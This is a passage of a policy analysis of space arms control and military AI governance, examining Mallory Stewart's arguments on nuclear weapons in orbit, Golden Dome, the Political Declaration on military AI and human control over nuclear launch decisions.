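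A nuclear explosion in space would destroy satellites without directly harming people on the ground. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) describes two stages of damage. First, a burst of radiation would hit every spacecraft in its line of sight. The Earth's magnetic field would then trap electrons from the radioactive remains for weeks or years, and satellites passing through them would gradually fail. The explosion would damage Russian and Chinese satellites as well as American ones.

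The Outer Space Treaty prohibits countries from placing a nuclear weapon in orbit but not from developing one on Earth. The United States and Japan therefore proposed a Security Council resolution that repeated the ban and also called on states not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit. The resolution had 65 co-sponsors, and in April 2024 thirteen Council members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

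Russia had proposed an amendment against all weapons in space and, according to Stewart, refused to reinforce the nuclear ban without that broader commitment. She asked why Putin needed a veto if, as he said, he had no intention of putting a nuclear weapon in space. Her question is fair, but some governments saw Russia's wider proposal as more than a pretext, since Russia's own draft resolution split the Council seven to seven that May. Later that year the General Assembly passed a resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space with, by Stewart's recollection, about 165 votes. The resolution is not binding, but the United States still endorsed it in a 2025 statement to the UN's outer space committee.

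The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit meets the first part of Stewart's test but not the second. At CSIS she said that proving Russia had given up the programme would be "a really hard thing to do". In May 2026 her organisation, the Council on Strategic Risks, held a meeting in Geneva with two partners to consider how compliance could be checked. Telescopes and radars can track a satellite but can't detect what it carries. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, some of the experts thought an inspecting satellite could detect gamma rays from nuclear material, even without the owner's help. Taking an X-ray would require two satellites lined up on either side of the suspect one, so in practice the owner would have to cooperate. Approaching a suspected nuclear weapon uninvited could itself cause a crisis. The experts placed most of their hope in combining several methods, and in governments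 being deterred by the expectation of getting caught.

### Borrowing from other agreements

Exposing a violation matters less if no institution can act on it. The Outer Space Treaty has no organisation of its own, so Washington took the matter to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. In her 2023 lecture at the South African Institute of International Affairs, Stewart recalled that Russia's veto had also blocked the UN from deciding who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organisation, and its members created a team there to identify the attackers. Stewart cited this and the addition of Novichok agents to the convention's lists as creative adaptations of arms control tools.

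She also said that these steps had deterred the use of chemical weapons. A year later, at CSIS, she accused Russia of continuing to use riot control agents in Ukraine and mentioned an allegation that it had used a more serious chemical weapon. Naming the culprit evidently does not stop every government, but it does make denial harder.

The lecture also mentioned the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, in which countries with and without nuclear weapons work on how to inspect disarmament. When a state dismantles a warhead, inspectors need to be sure that it is real and that nobody has swapped it for a fake, but they must not learn how it was designed. France and Germany ran exercises in Jülich, Germany, in 2019 and 2022, in which an international team followed a mock warhead through a simulated dismantlement. The inspectors relied on seals, controlled access and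 measurements that would not reveal secrets. Such exercises allow governments to find weak points in a procedure before a treaty depends on it. Inspecting a satellite before launch would pose the same difficulty, since its owner would also have secrets to protect.

### Golden Dome and the offer of a trade

Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025 to protect the whole United States, and the plan includes interceptors based in space. Raju writes that these would be the first weapons a state had openly deployed in orbit. Stewart, by then out of office, set out her objections that December in an article with Andrew Facini, a colleague at the Council on Strategic Risks.

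The shield's satellites would carry small, fast missiles to hit an intercontinental missile shortly after launch, while its engines were still burning. Facini and Stewart (2025), in *We Might Regret Golden Dome’s Greatest Ambition*, accept that this is more likely to work technically than President Reagan's similar plan of the 1980s, but they worry about the consequences of success. If Russia and China could no longer rely on their long-range missiles to get through, they would look for weapons that the interceptors could not reach. Interceptors in orbit cannot hit anything under the sea or cruise missiles that stay in the atmosphere, and hitting a manoeuvring hypersonic missile from above is close to impossible. Russia has already tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, the underwater drone.

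The other way to beat the shield is to fire more missiles and add decoys, which costs the attacker less than it costs the defender to respond. Satellites in low orbit are always moving, so only a few are near a given launch site at any moment. The defender therefore has to buy many satellites to have one more in the right place.

Facini and Stewart think the result would be less warning and more fear of a surprise attack. Warning time runs from detection to impact, so a cruise missile can give less warning than an intercontinental missile even though it is far slower. Satellites detect an intercontinental missile almost as soon as it takes off, about half an hour before it could reach the United States from Russia. A cruise missile may fly for hours and appear on radar only in the last few minutes.

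Facini and Stewart propose that Washington offer to limit the space-based interceptors, or pause work on them, if Russia and China accept equal restraint on weapons that worry the United States. Russia's are chiefly Burevestnik and Poseidon, and for China they name fractional orbital bombardment systems, which send a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit before bringing it down. The United States would keep its shorter-range defences and spend more on sensors. They add that interceptors could create debris, and that abandoning the norm on debris would damage Washington's credibility.

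The proposal is hard to reconcile with Stewart's earlier argument. The Russian-Chinese treaty she opposed in office would have banned the interceptors she now wants to limit, and any agreement on them would need a definition of at least one kind of space weapon. She could answer that a declared American programme is much easier to describe than weapons in general. Even so, the trade is not yet ready to become a treaty by her own test, because the article does not explain how each side would check the other. Analysts can detect many missile tests, but they would find it harder to confirm that Russia had no finished torpedoes in storage.

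Three analysts defended the shield in CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025). Tom Karako argued that a perfect defence is impossible, so the finished system will be more limited than its critics fear, and that Russia and China have extensive air and missile defences of their own. Kari Bingen conceded that several hundred warheads would be hard to stop, but thought the shield could stop a few. An enemy could then no longer force concessions by threatening a small strike, and would have to choose between a massive attack and none. This is a serious benefit, and Facini and Stewart pay it little attention. Their answer to Karako is that the United States carefully explained the limits of its existing, much smaller system to Moscow and Beijing, "albeit in vain".

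Heather Williams, the third analyst, said that the United States had "zero leverage right now for arms control", and wondered whether Golden Dome might give Beijing a reason to talk. She would not build it for that purpose, and she saw no interest in risk reduction in either capital. Facini and Stewart also count on the shield as leverage, so the disagreement is over whether Washington should be willing to bargain it away. There is a precedent from 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the missile defences they were both working on.

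The first reactions gave little sign that the leverage would work. Raju quotes a Russian official who said in January 2025 that the project "puts an end to the prospects of strategic offensive arms reduction", and reports that Russia and China jointly condemned it that May. Raju also doubts that Golden Dome will clearly change the Russian and Chinese arsenals, because both countries were modernising them before it was announced. That weakens both the article's warning about an arms race and the hope that stopping the interceptors would stop the other weapons.

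The interceptors were still only planned when Stewart discussed them in 2026. Trump has put the cost of the whole system at $175 billion, while independent estimates cited by Raju range from $161 billion to $542 billion. In November 2025 Karako complained that companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars preparing and that "nothing has been put under contract yet". An early pause would be easy to verify, since nobody would have to remove anything from orbit. But Williams noted that Russia and China already question whether the United States can build the shield, so they are unlikely to offer much in return for a promise not to build it.

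## Artificial intelligence: why she puts norms before a treaty

Other countries can track the debris when a missile destroys a satellite, but they have nothing to track when an army starts using AI to pick its targets. It would therefore be hard to write a treaty on military AI that meets the standard Stewart applied to space, which is that a binding rule must have clear terms and compliance must be checkable.

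As assistant secretary, she objected to an early AI treaty mainly because AI had no agreed definition and was changing fast. "Is it machine learning, is it intelligent learning, is it something in between?" she asked Kimball and Giacomo in April 2024. When they asked whether she saw a place for a binding agreement, she said "Eventually, yes", if governments could agree on the best way forward. She considered norms compatible with a treaty. The United States was then supporting an Austrian resolution at the UN on autonomous weapons and expert talks on the subject in Geneva.

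The Geneva talks show how hard it is to agree on definitions. An expert group has led them since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that in 2025 the group still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, because looser wording might cover ordinary guided missiles. Most others thought that "select" already included "identify", and that the extra word would make the rule too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most governments wanted to drop it because keeping it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage property.

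Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to a deeper disagreement over which weapons a future agreement should leave unrestricted. Stewart was right that the definitions are missing, but if governments disagree about the words because they want different rules, more work on vocabulary won't produce shared definitions.

Her argument is also open to abuse. In a June position paper, the Russian Federation (2026) called it premature even to discuss restrictions before governments agree on a "basic language", including a definition of AI. It also rejected standards of "responsible" use, arguing that nobody has settled who decides what is responsible, and accused a group of leading countries of using such standards to hold others back. Russia thus uses the lack of an agreed definition to delay a treaty, while also rejecting the norms Stewart wanted as preparation for one. It does, however,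 list definitions and voluntary confidence-building measures among possible topics for talks.

Governments could avoid this problem by regulating what armies do with AI and leaving the technology undefined, as many of them recommended to the UN secretary-general in 2025. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch, for example, doesn't require anyone to distinguish AI from ordinary software, and it would not become obsolete when a better model appeared. Stewart's objections are strong against a general treaty on military AI but much weaker against a rule on a single use, the kind she favoured in space.

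### The Political Declaration

Her main instrument was the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement that the United States launched in February 2023. It covers every military use of AI, from personnel decisions to weapons. According to the summary in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), governments that endorse it agree to keep their use of AI within international law, test systems rigorously, train the people who operate them and build in safeguards.

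In April 2024, Stewart counted 54 endorsing countries, and another 14 had observed a recent meeting. Three working groups were to turn the principles into practice. The United States and Bahrain led one on assurance, meaning technical evidence that a system is reliable enough to use, and Canada and Portugal led one on accountability. Austria co-chaired the third. Austria also wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so its role supports her claim that governments could pursue both the principles and a treaty.

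She said the Declaration should prevent, for example, a military from moving an AI system designed for one use to a different setting without adapting it. Suppose an army trains software to spot armoured vehicles in drone footage of open desert. It works well there, partly because almost every large vehicle in the area is military. Commanders then use it in a city full of buses, lorries and building machinery. The error rate measured in the desert no longer applies, and the software may report a bus as a tank with as much confidence as before. The remedy is to retest the system in the new setting and retrain both the software and its operators.

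A treaty inspector would be little help here, because the army has the same program on the same computers before and after the move. Only the army's own staff are well placed to catch the mistake, which is a good reason to begin with shared professional standards. It also means other governments can't tell whether a country that endorsed the Declaration is following it.

An operator may not catch the mistake either. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, and someone who has seen the software get it right for months in the desert has little reason to doubt it in the city. Kimball and Giacomo raised reports that Israel was using an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. They asked Stewart whether this was the sort of bias the Declaration was meant to avoid, not whether the reports were accurate. She agreed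 that countries should take steps to prevent automation bias but said she could not speak specifically to the Lavender reports.

Her caution is understandable in a serving official, but it exposes a weakness in the approach. A norm without inspectors or penalties depends on governments being willing to say when someone has broken it. Stewart did this readily after Russia's anti-satellite test, which left visible debris, but she was more cautious about Lavender, where the facts were disputed and the country involved was an American partner.

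Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, says that diplomacy on the Declaration's principles has stalled under the second Trump administration, which wants the US military to adopt AI faster. The United States has also turned against much milder steps at the UN. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, recalls that it voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later it voted against a successor that did little more than arrange three days of informal discussion. The General Assembly passed the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to five, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against. In its explanation of vote, the United States promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

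Stewart argues for starting with norms because governments that won't accept a treaty may accept something softer. But neither China nor Russia did so on military AI in general. China had not endorsed the Declaration by September 2024 (Carnegie Council, 2024), and Russia calls such small-group initiatives destructive.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

They have come closer on nuclear weapons, which the Declaration does not mention. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that an early draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear use, but the final text left it out. Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

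The commitment remained in other statements. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had promised to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024, Stewart's deputy, Paul Dean, restated it more simply, saying the decision "would only be made by a human being". Fox News reported that he invited China and Russia to make a similar statement and called it an extremely important norm of responsible behaviour. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

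Russia followed in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It said that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in its handling of nuclear weapons and would continue to do so as technology advanced. *Messages from Moscow*, a commentary from that April, describes this as apparently the first Russian statement of its kind. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Trump administration reaffirmed the American position in May, promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases when informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. All P5 members have now accepted the principle in some form.

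However, none of them voted for a December 2025 UN resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies that would keep command systems containing AI under human control and stop those systems from starting a nuclear attack by themselves. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, gives the result as 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. These governments seem willing to state the principle in their own words but not to let others tell them how to apply it.

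Outsiders cannot easily check whether a government is keeping the pledge. An inspector would need access to some of its most secret systems, and programmers could change the software after the inspector left. Even full access might not be enough. An officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is a human in the loop whether he weighs the evidence or simply presses the button, and an observer in the room might not be able to tell which he did.

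The pledge also does little about what happens before the decision. Suppose an AI system examines satellite images for signs that a rival is moving its missiles, and a second combines the results with radar data. An analyst uses a chatbot to summarise the findings, planning software ranks the possible responses, and the president then decides. If the first system mistook a convoy of fuel lorries for missile launchers, the error may reach the president as a confident assessment, and Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI contributed to it. This could happen in many places. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them.

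In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. But in March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, where it helped interpret large streams of data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February, treats AI as already present in parts of the nuclear command system.

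Shanahan thinks AI could also improve early warning, help verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. Participants in the February meeting saw less risk in using AI for research than in using it to advise a president during a crisis. One of them valued delay because it gives diplomats time to calm things down.

Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American, British and French pledge also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision. Read literally, that would include much of the work of warning and analysis. No government has explained what human control over informing a president would involve, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

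### Her views since leaving office

At a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in Chicago in July 2025, Stewart gave an interview that appeared in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* Speaking for herself, she said that nuclear danger was easier to grasp than AI because "it's not an evolving risk". She explained that weapons programmes change but the underlying capacity of the weapon does not. With AI, she said, governments had to reduce risk and build resilience as much as they could and then "every single second, re-evaluate and re-adapt".

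Most AI models do not rewrite themselves once an army has installed them, and Shanahan, writing two months later, knew of no true self-learning system in the field. But developers keep replacing the models, and users keep finding new uses for them. Stewart's practical conclusion therefore still holds, because an army can learn little about this year's version from a safety test on last year's.

She also worried that America's "arms racing" and its move away from regulation would make all the problems of AI worse. Yet she thought that cutting AI off entirely would be a problem too. She compared AI with nuclear science, which had produced new medicines as well as bombs, and said that AI might do similar good. She advised people who warn about the risks to find arguments that would appeal to an audience that wants to gain power from AI.

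At Boston University that November, she said the Political Declaration was meant to give governments a basis for agreeing on what threats AI could pose and how to approach them, and had never been meant to ban military AI. Salvador's *Pardee Welcomes Mallory Stewart to Discuss the Future of Arms Control* has "AI's Potential" in its title but records nothing specific that she said about AI's benefits, so her Chicago remark about medicine is more informative.

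She also questioned what she called the "mantra" that non-binding commitments are weaker because nobody can verify them. She cited the American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite tests. That example is weak support for non-binding commitments on AI, because other countries can't see whether an army retested its targeting software before moving it.

### The case for binding rules

In November 2026, Austria and six other countries led a push for governments to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Halfway through the conference, 98 governments were in favour, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference worked by consensus, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate",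 Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Stanciuc says in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that the 128 countries will go on talking until 2028.

The governments that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would not bind Russia or the United States if they stayed out, though it might put some pressure on them. Stewart could cite this as proof that a treaty is out of reach for now. Austria could reply that neither ten years of discussion nor a voluntary declaration has brought Russia any closer to agreeing.

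Kimball told another meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate". His proposals include a commitment, preferably binding, to build barriers into command systems so that software cannot start or escalate a nuclear attack without human approval. AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to the launch system, and nobody would use AI to choose nuclear targets. Governments would report regularly to a group of experts on how they were using AI.

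These rules are more precise than a promise of human control, and an engineer could at least check whether a cable is absent. It is less clear that any nuclear power would let a foreign engineer do so. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball also calls for independent audits, which would meet the same resistance.

American policy since 2024 partly supports Kimball's view. The United States changed its vote on military AI within a year of an election, and diplomacy around the Declaration stalled. A treaty might have been harder to drop, though Russia's suspension of New START shows that treaties are not safe either. But the promise of human control over nuclear use survived the same change of president. It is narrow, it requires the United States to give up little, and few leaders would want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. These facts probably did more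 to preserve the promise than its legal form did.

### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think even talking about such agreements is dangerous. They agree with Stewart that counting and capping won't work, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email with "no inspectable change in inventory". They conclude that meaningful verification is almost impossible. In their view, China would sign and then cheat, while American courts and agencies would make American companies comply. Much of this reasoning comes from a part of the paper that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote after a conversation with one of them.

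They propose instead to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea what they need to build advanced AI, including chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and skilled people. They admit the existing controls leak. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities have sought access to such chips through cloud services. They think the advantage could last up to ten years with better enforcement.

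Their argument is a serious objection to a treaty that limits how capable AI may become, because the side that obeyed it could fall behind, but it is a much weaker objection to the measures Stewart proposed. The United States loses nothing by testing its targeting software properly and keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches, even if China does not do the same. China's record also does not fit their claim that it is eager for arms control on AI. It stayed out of the Political Declaration and abstained on the UN resolution about nuclear command, whereas a government that wanted to bind its rivals with rules it planned to break would be expected to support both. China does promote its own plans for AI governance, so their suspicion may be better founded there.

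Dodge and Hochberg also describe a case that neither export controls nor a declaration among governments would fully address. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. The company then chose which defenders would get early access. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading AI laboratories have become powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. They say that whether and how a laboratory releases a model can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. On that view, arms control has to involve the laboratories as well as governments.

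Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting suggested that AI companies could set their own limits, for instance by refusing to let anyone use their models in nuclear launch authority. Kimball accepts that company leaders have a moral responsibility to help but does not think anyone can count on people who profit from the race. Stewart's Declaration leaves the question to national governments, since states rather than companies endorse it.
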